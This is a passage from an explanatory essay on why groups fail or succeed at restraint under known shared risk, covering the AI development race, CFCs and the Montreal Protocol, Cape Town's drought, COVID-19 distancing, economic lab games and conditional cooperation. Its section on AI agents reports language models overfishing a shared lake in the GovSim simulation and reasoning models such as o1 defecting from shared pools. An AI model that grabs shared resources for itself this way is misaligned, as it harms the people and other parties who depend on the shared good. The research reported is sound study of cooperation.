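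Others think the fear is overstated or the remedy would be worse. Altman and Brockman argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so by his own estimate a long delay would lead to more deaths. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, warns that officials with the power to switch AI off might misuse that power, and that rules only large companies can afford to follow would shut out newcomers. If the danger is small, the race is not a collective failure, but that can't explain why people who say the danger is large keep racing.

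AI developers may warn about the race because warnings are good for business. In 2023 the Los Angeles Times asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it uses fear to get rules written in its favor. Semafor's Reed Albergotti adds that a slowdown would spare the companies some of the rising cost of each new model and show investors a clearer path to profit. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public and voters are wary of the industry.

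Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's second essay. A stock index added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the essay's effect is unknown. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the more serious complaint that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. Anthropic's October prospectus had already listed the delay among the risks to investors. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, but Anthropic will make that judgment itself.

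## Ozone, Cape Town's water and COVID-19: warnings followed by restraint

The AI companies paused some of their work only after accidents, years after their leaders had first warned of the danger. In other cases people held back much sooner. Americans stopped buying spray cans after scientists linked them to damage in the ozone layer, households in Cape Town halved their water use as the city's dams emptied, and American consumers stayed away from shops in the first weeks of COVID-19. These cases are good evidence that awareness is enough, although rules, prices and substitutes arrived at about the same time as the warnings, and each may explain part of the change.

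### Spray cans before the American ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy much of the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions leave it unchanged. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground and more people would get skin cancer.

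American shoppers reacted to the ozone warnings before the government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Richard Benedick, who later led the American delegation in the ozone treaty talks, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the market for spray cans had fallen by nearly two-thirds before federal regulation.

Shoppers gave up very little by avoiding CFC sprays, because pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job. Manufacturers could fill their cans with butane or similar gases, which cost less than CFCs. In 1975 S.C. Johnson, which makes waxes and polishes, announced that it would stop using CFCs, a change that was cheap to make and appealed to worried customers.

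Other things may also have reduced sales. Oregon voted for its own ban in 1975 and federal agencies announced their plans soon afterwards, so some manufacturers were preparing for a law they expected. The United States was also in a recession in 1975. Europeans heard the same warning, but most kept buying CFC sprays into the 1980s.

Americans also did not cut back much on CFCs that were harder to replace. World production of the main CFCs dipped after the mid-1970s but was rising again by the early 1980s, as manufacturers used more of them in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam, and to clean electronic parts. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. By then people had known of the danger for years, but that knowledge had changed little except which aerosol products they bought.

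### The Montreal Protocol

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It required members to halve their use of CFCs by about the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. The protocol was a success for scientific advice, and governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole.

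The United States also had good reason to heed this warning whatever other countries did. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, would be worth about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, and about $3.6 trillion if the others did. The estimate covers more than a century and depends heavily on the value it gives to future lives, but because the benefits of acting alone were about 65 times the cost, large errors would not change the conclusion. Like a company in the earlier example whose own share of the added safety exceeds its costs, the United States faced no social dilemma.

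Countries with fewer skin cancer cases or less money had weaker reasons to join. The treaty changed their incentives by barring members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling CFCs to them or importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade measures were decisive. They turned a social dilemma into a coordination problem, because a country loses little trade by staying out of a small treaty, but staying out costs more than complying once most of its trading partners have joined.

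Poorer countries also got money and ten more years to comply. China and India knew about the danger in 1987 but did not join then. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay poorer countries' additional costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Companies had been aware of the problem since 1974, but they invested seriously in replacements only once they expected limits on CFCs. DuPont announced in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The new chemicals then made it easier for governments to tighten the treaty.

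### Recovery, and the uses that the rules leave out

Members of the ozone treaty have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers it. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, the WMO. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), which reports new American measurements, gives the 2070s as the expected recovery date for the Antarctic hole. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

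The size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to this recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the difference mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much of these chemicals as in 2000.

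The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting gases that factories use as ingredients for other chemicals. Governments had assumed that only 0.5% of these gases would escape and that factories would use less of them over time. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, estimated that 3.6% typically escapes and calculated that leaks at this rate could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. The exempt use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

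Controlled uses nearly disappeared while exempt uses of related chemicals more than doubled, in the same industry and under the same treaty. Some of this growth reflects ignorance, since governments did not expect the leaks to be so large. But general awareness that these gases destroy ozone did not stop chemical companies from using them where the law allowed it.

Enforcement has also depended on independent measurements. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that countries claimed to have stopped making, had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Similarly, the atmosphere now contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can explain. In November 2026 members agreed to share more data on HFC-23 voluntarily,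 but they did not agree on terms for hosting new monitoring stations.

Many of the gases that replaced the older ones are HFCs, the family that includes HFC-23. HFCs do not harm ozone but they warm the climate, and in 2016 members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them too. At the November meeting, also held in Kigali, Rwandan environment minister Bernadette Arakwiye said that "signals only matter when they are backed by clear rules", according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Members agreed on $695 million for poorer countries for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it unspent money from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was $965 million.

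### Cape Town's drought

Three dry winters from 2015 to 2017 nearly emptied the dams that supply Cape Town. Officials warned of "Day Zero", when they would shut off most household taps and each resident would have to queue for 25 litres of water a day.

The average household cut its use from 540 litres a day in January 2015 to 280 in January 2018, a fall of 48%, according to Booysen, Visser and Burger (2019) in *Temporal case study of household behavioural response to Cape Town's "Day Zero"*. The city took many measures over those years:

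| Date | Measure or event |
|---|---|
| January 2016 | Stricter limits on watering gardens and higher tariffs |
| July 2017 | Limit of 87 litres per person a day |
| September 2017 | Fines for households that use more than 20,000 litres a month |
| October 2017 | Disaster plan describing how the city would ration water |
| January 2018 | Mayor calls Day Zero in April likely; city publishes its map of household use |
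| February 2018 | Limit of 50 litres per person a day and much steeper tariffs |
| March 2018 | City's governing party announces that Day Zero will not come that year |
| Mid-2018 | Good rains begin to refill the dams |

Most of the fall in water use came before the Day Zero date of January 2018 and the tariffs and limits of February 2018, so they cannot explain most of it. Booysen and colleagues found the sharpest change after the October plan, which attracted heavy news coverage. A warning therefore probably did matter, but it was a very concrete one about queues and dry taps within months, and it came from officials who were already fining people.

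In February 2018 the monthly bill for a household using 50,000 litres also rose from about 2,900 rand to more than 20,000. The city fitted flow restrictors to the pipes of many heavy users, which limited their use whether or not they were persuaded to save. The restrictors cut off the water once a household had used its daily allowance, typically 350 litres.

Cape Town's water map let neighbors check on one another. It marked homes that used less than 10,500 litres a month with a green dot. A missing dot could suggest that a household was wasting water, though sometimes the city just lacked a reading. The whole city got the map at once, in the middle of the crisis, so nobody can say how much water it saved.

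### What the messages achieved in Cape Town

The evidence about messages is much better. In November 2015, before the worst of the crisis, the city and economists at the University of Cape Town began a six-month randomized trial with more than 400,000 households (Water&Sanitation Africa, 2020). The city sent nine groups different messages with their bills and kept a tenth group as a comparison. Some messages gave tips for saving water or showed how the bill rose with use, and others compared a household's use with the neighborhood average, according to *Case study in Cape Town proves value of behavioural nudges*, a note by South Africa's Water Research Commission. Others promised recognition to households that saved or appealed to the public good.

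*Behavioural nudges for water conservation in unequal settings* (Brick, De Martino and Visser, 2023) found that after six months the messages had reduced water use by an average of 0.6% to 1.3%, depending on the message. Promising recognition worked best. Wealthier households, which use far more water, responded most to recognition, appeals and comparisons, while information about costs also influenced low- to middle-income households. The poorest households did not respond to any of the messages. They had less use to cut, and the city subsidized their water.

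Every group faced the same tariffs and restrictions, so the differences between groups measure what the messages added. They are tiny compared with the 48% fall. But the comparison group also knew about the drought, from the news and from its own brown lawns, so the trial measured the effect of an additional message, not of awareness as a whole. Visser and Brick cautioned that an analysis of the 2017 savings would also have to consider other campaigns and the lower pressure in the pipes.

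Small savings can still matter when the margin is narrow. In a working paper on the same trial, Brick, DeMartino and Visser (2019) estimated that the messages delayed the final crisis point by almost three weeks, long enough for the first rain to arrive. A saving of 1.3% over two years could produce such a delay, because it equals about nine and a half days of ordinary use, or 19 days for a city that has halved its use. But every household would have to save as much as those that got the most effective message, and keep doing so for two years after a short campaign, so 19 days is closer to an upper limit than a typical result.

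Household restraint was also only part of the reason the city's water lasted. The national government cut how much water farms could take from the shared dams, and in February 2018 a farmers' association released some of its own stored water to the city. Some wealthy residents drilled boreholes, which reduced their use of city water but not necessarily their total water use.

### Staying home before the orders

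The strongest evidence that people will act on a warning without being ordered to comes from the spring of 2020. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, economists at the University of Chicago, used mobile phone location data to count visits to more than two million American businesses. In *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (2021), they compared businesses in the same local area that faced different rules because a state or county border separated them. Moline, Illinois, for example, was under a stay-at-home order, while Davenport, Iowa, across the Mississippi, was not.

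Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, but the legal orders explained only 7 of them. Visits began to fall before the orders took effect, and they fell further where more people had died of COVID-19 nearby. Customers also moved from crowded stores to quieter ones, as they would if they feared catching the virus. Lifting the state orders raised visits only slightly.

Comparing two sides of a border misses anything that affected both. In mid-March the federal government declared a national emergency, most schools closed and major sports leagues stopped playing, which influenced people in both Davenport and Moline. An order can also influence people outside the area it covers. Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, found that Americans moved around less when states with close social or geographic ties to their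 own adopted restrictions. The 7 points are therefore a good estimate of what a local order added, but they probably understate the total effect of government action.

A comparison between countries avoids part of this problem. Denmark closed many businesses in March 2020, while Sweden left most of them open. Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020), in *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic in Scandinavia*, used bank records to show that spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and 29% in Denmark. Sweden did ban large gatherings and advise people to keep their distance, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of warnings. Even so, the small difference in spending is hard to reconcile with the claim that people stayed home mainly because the law made them.

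In the same records, Denmark's restrictions reduced spending most among young adults, who had little to fear from the virus. Older Danes cut their spending less than older Swedes did, probably because the restrictions had made it safer for them to go out. Voluntary distancing therefore came largely from people protecting themselves, while the law did more to restrain those who mainly endangered others. Visits to shops are only a rough measure of the harm, since a few crowded parties can spread more infection than many quick grocery trips.

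Staying home was also easier for office workers, who could work from home and have food delivered, than for cleaners and warehouse workers, who could not. Weill, Stigler and colleagues (2020), in *Social distancing responses to COVID-19 emergency declarations strongly differentiated by income*, found that residents of the wealthiest areas went from moving around the most to the least. People also became less careful as the months passed, an effect often called pandemic fatigue.

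### What the three cases had in common

None of these cases involved a distant, invisible danger that people averted at great expense to themselves. Each had at least some of the following conditions:

| Condition | Ozone | Cape Town | COVID-19, spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near or personal danger | Skin cancer, mostly decades away | Dry taps within months | Serious illness within weeks |
| Visible conduct | National reports and air measurements | Meter readings and a public map | Crowded or empty shops and streets |
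| Cheap alternative | Yes for spray cans, later for most other uses | Few, apart from boreholes for the wealthy | Remote work and deliveries for some |
| Authority able to enforce | Governments, with trade bans against outsiders | The city, which controlled the pipes | State and local governments, with limited policing |

Ozone loss was the most remote danger of the three, and a cheap alternative accounted for much of the restraint. Cape Town's residents had few alternatives, but they faced a deadline and a city government that could restrict their supply. Precautions against COVID-19 required the least enforcement at first, because the people who took them got much of the benefit.

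Restraint was weakest where these conditions were missing. CFC use grew again in refrigeration and electronics before the treaty made substitutes profitable. Cape Town's poorest households, whose water was subsidized, did not respond to messages about saving it. Young Swedes, who risked little by going out, cut their spending less than young Danes did.

These cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they can't show how often people hold back under the same conditions. In the mackerel dispute, a near danger and visible catches were not enough to produce restraint without a cheap alternative or an authority able to enforce limits. Several conditions changed together in Cape Town and in the ozone case, so the historical record alone isn't enough to separate their effects. An experiment can separate them by giving groups the same warning and changing one condition at a time.

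## Laboratory games with a known collective loss

Economists and biologists have built games in which a group of strangers can lose real money together. The organizers tell every player how large the loss would be, how likely it is and how much the group must pay to prevent it. Everyone gets the same instructions, so the players start with something close to common knowledge of the danger, and ignorance of it can't explain a group's failure to prevent the loss.

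### Six players and a target of 120 euros

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) provided the model for many later experiments. In each group, six students received €40 each. In each of ten rounds they anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account, then saw what the others had paid. If the account held at least €120 at the end, all six took home the money they had kept. If it fell short, a random draw decided whether they lost that money. The chance of losing it was 90% for ten groups, 50% for ten and 10% for ten, and every player knew the figure. The money in the account paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate, so players never got it back.

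If every player pays €2 in every round, each gives up €20 and is certain to keep the other €20. If nobody pays, each player still has €40 but may lose it. At a 90% risk of loss, each keeps an average of €4.

| Chance of losing everything after a failure | Kept by each player if all pay €2 a round | Average result if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
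| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The 10% groups had no financial reason to reach the target, so their result doesn't show that people ignore warnings. At 50%, reaching the target and keeping the money are worth the same on average. The 90% groups are the real test because each player could expect to end up five times better off if the group succeeded, and everyone knew it. Half of these groups still failed, though only narrowly.

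Despite the name that Milinski and colleagues gave it, the game at 90% is mostly a coordination problem. If the other five players have paid €100 in total, the sixth does best to add the missing €20. If they have paid nothing, the sixth can't reach the target alone. But players can also disagree about who should pay. If one refuses from the start, the other five can still succeed by paying €24 each. That leaves them €16, far more than the €4 they could expect if the group failed, while the player who refused keeps €40. Everyone can therefore hope that somebody else will cover a shortfall, and if several players count on this, the group may miss its target.

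Milinski and colleagues concluded that one way to prevent the collective loss is to convince people that failure will very probably bring them a large personal loss. Their results partly support this. Someone who mistakes a 90% risk for a 10% risk will probably act like the players in the 10% groups, none of which succeeded. A warning that corrected the mistake could raise a group's chance of success from almost zero to about half.

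*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes a related experiment in which Milinski and others asked groups of six students to pay into a pool that the organizers would double and spend on a newspaper advertisement about the climate. Players gave more after reading expert information on climate research, and substantially more when the others could recognize them by a pseudonym. Players known for generosity could hope for something in return, because the same students were also playing a second game in which they could help one another.

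### Richer players, poorer players and announced intentions

Real groups are rarely equal, and they usually talk about their plans. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) added inequality and communication to the game, with 240 students and a 50% risk. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds. In equal groups it paid €2 a round for each player. In unequal groups it paid €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, which left the first three with €28 each and the others with €40 when they began choosing for themselves. In half the groups, players could also pledge how much they would pay, after round three and again after round seven, knowing that the pledges were non-binding.

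Without announcements, five of ten equal groups reached the target but only two of ten unequal groups did. With announcements, seven equal groups and six unequal ones succeeded. Players mostly paid what they had announced. Unequal groups announced an average of €32.60 for the last three rounds and paid €31.80.

Inequality hurt because poorer players had no financial reason to help unless the richer ones paid more than an equal share. Paying €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds costs €14. A richer player who did this would finish with €26, against an average of €20 if the group gave up, while a poorer player would average €14 either way. In successful groups, the richer players did pay more, and they started early, giving an average of €3.17 in the first free round compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. After the game, 90% of the poorer players but only 62% of the richer ones agreed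 that the rich should have paid more. The states that fish for mackerel have a similar unresolved question about how to divide the burden.

With only ten groups of each kind, the rise from two successes to six could be due to chance. Across equal and unequal groups, 13 of 20 succeeded with announcements and 7 of 20 without. The equal groups did much better than the groups that faced the same 50% risk in 2008, even without announcements. One likely reason is that the computer's opening payments had put every group on schedule. After those payments, an equal player could expect €20 from carrying on and €17 from giving up.

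Groups can also reach a target unfairly. Two later experiments with unequal starting sums, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* and *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, found that poorer players contributed disproportionately.

### When nobody knows exactly where the danger begins

In these games the group knows that €120 is enough, but fishers and governments seldom have such an exact figure. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that players coped well with uncertainty about how bad a loss would be, but stopped cooperating when they didn't know how much they had to contribute to prevent it. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they measured how much of this uncertainty a group can tolerate.

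Each of ten players could contribute up to 10 chips costing €0.10 each and 10 costing €1 each. Every chip contributed returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost €15. In one version the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others, the players knew only a range centered on 150, and the computer picked the threshold at random from that range after everyone had paid.

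When the group's contributions just reach the safe end of the range, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up a return of €0.05, a net gain of €0.95. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which costs the player €1.50 on average, so contributing is better. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected cost falls to €0.75, so holding back is better. The gain and the expected cost are equal at a width of 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Players face a coordination problem below that width and a social dilemma above it, although the average threshold is always 150.

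| Possible threshold | What the groups achieved | Players who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 were certain to avoid it; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | All 10 suffered the loss | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | All 10 suffered the loss | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 9 had no chance of avoiding it; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

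The last column helps explain why announcements worked in the game with a fixed target. In all five versions, players proposed a group target and announced what they would contribute, knowing that neither statement was binding. Keeping a pledge was in a player's own interest when the danger point was nearly certain. When it was less certain, Barrett and Dannenberg found that people used pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

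This experiment is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI advisors will help. Better foresight can change behavior even without enforcement, because it can turn a social dilemma into a coordination problem. But the improvement has to be large enough. Even when the range was cut from 100 chips to 20, every group suffered the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warning signals of a tipping point may be false, or may arrive when little time remains to act. An advisor that could say only that control over society might be lost somewhere within a wide range of conditions would leave the people it advises in the same position as the groups that failed.

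### Pledges that other players grade

The Paris Agreement asks governments to review one another's progress in the hope that scrutiny will make up for the lack of penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested this approach with 195 students in groups of five. Each player had 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones to contribute. The threshold lay between 50 and 100 chips, and each member of a group that missed it lost €20. The game was a social dilemma because holding back an expensive chip gained a player €0.95 but raised that player's expected loss by only €0.40 (€20 / 50).

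The groups chose a target, each player pledged an amount, and everyone then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions the players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do. The grades had no effect on anyone's earnings. Barrett (2015), in *Design of a Climate Agreement*, gives the averages for each version, out of a possible 100 chips:

| When players graded each other | Target | Total pledged | Total contributed |
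|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 84 | 75 | 58 |
| After the pledges | 95 | 90 | 64 |
| Between the two stages of contributions | 88 | 84 | 64 |
| After all contributions | 97 | 92 | 69 |

Grading after the pledges raised pledges by 15 chips but contributions by only 6. Grading at the end worked best, presumably because players expected it. It raised pledges by 17 chips and contributions by 11, which lowered the chance of disaster from 84% to 62% on average. None of the differences in contributions was statistically significant by the paper's main test, although the one for final grading came close. Targets and most pledges did rise clearly, so judging review only by what the groups promised would greatly overestimate its effect.

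Before anyone had paid, the students gave better grades to players who pledged more, because they had nothing else to judge. Midway through the game, only payments affected the grades. At the end, a player who had pledged a lot got a worse grade than one who had pledged less and paid the same amount. Students also graded their own conduct more generously than their fellow players did.

Groups playing under the same rules contributed very different amounts. In the version with final grading, group totals ranged from 25 to 95 chips. Across all versions, 11 of the 39 groups contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of these 11 included a player who had put in five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six worst groups averaged more than 1.5 such players each. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that one or two free riders nearly guarantee a bad result, partly because other players then cut their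 own contributions.

### Talk and fines in a shared resource

Announcing a number is a very limited form of communication. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied what happens when people who share a resource can discuss it. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested discussion, penalties, and the two together. The title refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's claim that agreements without force behind them are mere words.

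Eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared one, which worked like a fishery. Each token in the safe investment earned 5 units. If the group put X tokens into the shared investment, it earned 23X − X²/4 units in total, divided among the players in proportion to the tokens they had put in. The group earns the most by putting in 36 tokens, which yields 324 units more than investing them safely. But a player who puts in another token gets the full return on it and bears only part of the fall in everyone's returns. If all eight consider only their own earnings, each puts in 8 tokens, for a total of 64, and the group's extra earnings fall to 128 units, about 40% of the maximum.

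Players with plenty of tokens and no chance to talk did even worse, capturing only about 21% of the possible gain. The figures below are also for groups with plenty of tokens.

| What players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share after subtracting fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except invest | 21% | No fines |
| Talk once | 55% | No fines |
| Talk before every round | 73% | No fines |
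| Pay to fine one another, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines alone reduced overuse a little, but players spent so much on punishing each other that they would have been better off without fines. Groups that discussed the problem and chose their own fines very rarely needed to use them. These groups had volunteered for penalties, so they may have been more cooperative from the start.

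Later work supports communication more firmly than penalties. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a computer version in which players moved around a screen collecting tokens that grew back if enough remained. Fines increased the total harvest only when players could also communicate. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that non-binding agreements helped but fines did not, with or without an agreement. Their game, like Ostrom's, had nonlinear returns. Fines between players have worked better in simpler games where each contribution has a constant return.

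In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom pointed out that these gains contradict standard game theory, which treats a promise nobody can enforce as "cheap talk". Under that theory, players who only want money should agree to hold back and then take as much as they can, but many players do hold back.

### Why talk works, and in what size of group

Two reviews have combined the results of such experiments. David Sally's *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (1995) covered studies from 1958 to 1992 and found that letting people talk face to face raised cooperation by around 45 percentage points in games they played once. Daniel Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) also found that communication had a large effect, about one standard deviation (a measure of how much results normally vary). The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face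 discussion and 0.46 for written messages.

Unlike a warning, discussion lets players work out the best total together, ask each other for promises, and judge from a face or a voice who is likely to keep them. It may also make them care about the group. Dawes, van de Kragt and Orbell (1988) separated this last effect from the others by splitting people at random into two groups of seven. Discussion made people much more generous when their money benefited the group they had talked with, but hardly more generous when it benefited the other group. This seriously limits what discussion can do about climate change or AI, where most of the people who benefit from restraint are strangers to those who hold back.

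The evidence on larger groups is mixed, and "larger" usually means a dozen people. Balliet found that communication helped more in the larger groups in his sample. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested groups of 3, 7 and 11 in a game like Milinski's with a 50% risk. At every group size, players who could exchange simple messages about their mood and expectations kept paying even when their group was far behind, but larger groups still succeeded less often. One possible answer is to divide people into smaller groups. *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* compared groups of nine with trios in games and favored Ostrom's idea of starting with small units.

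A group of six coastal states or a few AI companies is about the size of the groups in these experiments, so their leaders could hold the kind of discussion that works. But each leader answers to people who would not take part, such as shareholders or voters. The students had no one like that to answer to, and they played for at most a few dozen euros. A whole population can't hold such a discussion, and a private message from an advisor is more like the written warnings than like one.

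### AI agents that share a resource

AI systems might fill this gap by negotiating with each other. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models can share a resource. In one scenario, five AI agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, so the agents can each take 10 tonnes every month indefinitely. If they each take 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and they empty the lake in the third. The agents discussed their catches between rounds.

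Most of the models emptied the lake, and even the best sustained the resource for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents overused the resource more when the researchers removed the discussion. They did better when told what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, because these models had trouble predicting the consequences of their own catches. People who already understand the consequences have less to gain from such a warning. The five agents normally ran on copies of the same model, which makes trust easier than it would be between the agents of rival companies.

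Models that reason better are not necessarily better at sharing. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed to a shared pool 96% of the time, while o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, did so 20% of the time. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a repeated game where agents could join a group that allowed penalties. Some older models built up stable cooperation, but the o1 series struggled to. A model that calculates the best move for itself in such games will tend to defect unless someone has given it another goal. Developers have since replaced all these models, and newer ones may behave differently.

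Results for delegation are more encouraging. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), people chose a simple program to play a version of Milinski's game for them. Groups that delegated contributed more and succeeded more often than groups that played for themselves, even though participants expected the programs to contribute less than people would. The benefit was smaller when people and programs played in the same group. Delegation probably helped because players who fix a program in advance can't act out of fear or retaliate when another player contributes too little in an early round. A modern AI advisor would not automatically have this advantage, because the person it advises could overrule it in any round.

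## Conditional cooperation and underestimating how much others care

In the laboratory games, one or two players who paid little often led the others to pay less too. Economists call people who contribute more when others do, or when they expect others to, conditional cooperators. Their response to a shared danger depends on their beliefs about other people as well as about the danger, and a warning usually corrects only their beliefs about the danger.

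### What people would give at each level of others' giving

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found a direct way to count conditional cooperators. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor lost 0.6. Each student would finish with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, and with 20 if nobody gave anything. A student who gave nothing while the other three gave everything would finish with 44. The students first had to answer ten questions about these rules correctly.

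Each student then made an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others would do. They also filled in a table stating how much they would give for each whole-number average the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. A die roll then picked one member of each group, whose table set their contribution based on what the other three had given. Any line of the table could therefore cost a student money. The groups played only once, so nobody could profit from a reputation for generosity.

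A purely selfish student would write 0 on every line, and 13 of the 44 did. Half of the students (22) gave more when the others gave more. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. The last three fitted none of these patterns. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly, and most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others' average. Only 12% of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were above the others' average.

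Replications have found similar proportions. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined tables from more than 7,000 participants across 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was again the most common pattern, free-riding was frequent, and very few people gave a substantial amount unconditionally.

The meaning of these tables is less settled. Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016) had people play against computers, so that nobody else gained from their contributions, and about half still filled in their tables like conditional cooperators. Some participants may copy others because they misunderstand the game and think matching earns them more. But a later experiment changed the payoffs so that matching helped the group only at some levels of giving. Most people who had matched one for one did so only where it helped, which suggests that they understood the game.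 The true share of willing cooperators is probably below half, but how far below is unclear.

### Why giving falls when most people are willing

Suppose three exact matchers and one free-rider play the game repeatedly. In the first round, each matcher gives 10 tokens and the free-rider gives nothing. Each matcher sees that the other three gave an average of 6.7 tokens (10 + 10 + 0, divided by three), and gives 6.7 in the next round. The average they see then drops to 4.4. The table below shows what each willing player gives in this group and in two others, where the willing players give 90% of what they last saw the others give.

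| Round | Three exact matchers and a free-rider | Four players who give 90% | Three players who give 90% and a free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

Giving declines even in the group with no free-rider, because everyone gives slightly less than they see others give. With one free-rider, giving almost disappears within six rounds, even though no one in either group has changed their mind about whether the project is worthwhile. Three exact matchers would have given 20 tokens each in every round if the fourth player had done the same. In the Zurich experiment, about three in ten students were free-riders, so a random group of four would usually contain at least one. Fischbacher and colleagues concluded that stable cooperation was very unlikely among anonymous players,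 although most of them were not selfish.

Initial expectations also matter. Matchers who expect the others to give 4 tokens will start by giving 4, even if the others would gladly have given 10. A group whose members underestimate each other can therefore lose much of its possible gain even if nobody acts selfishly.

### A survey of 125 countries

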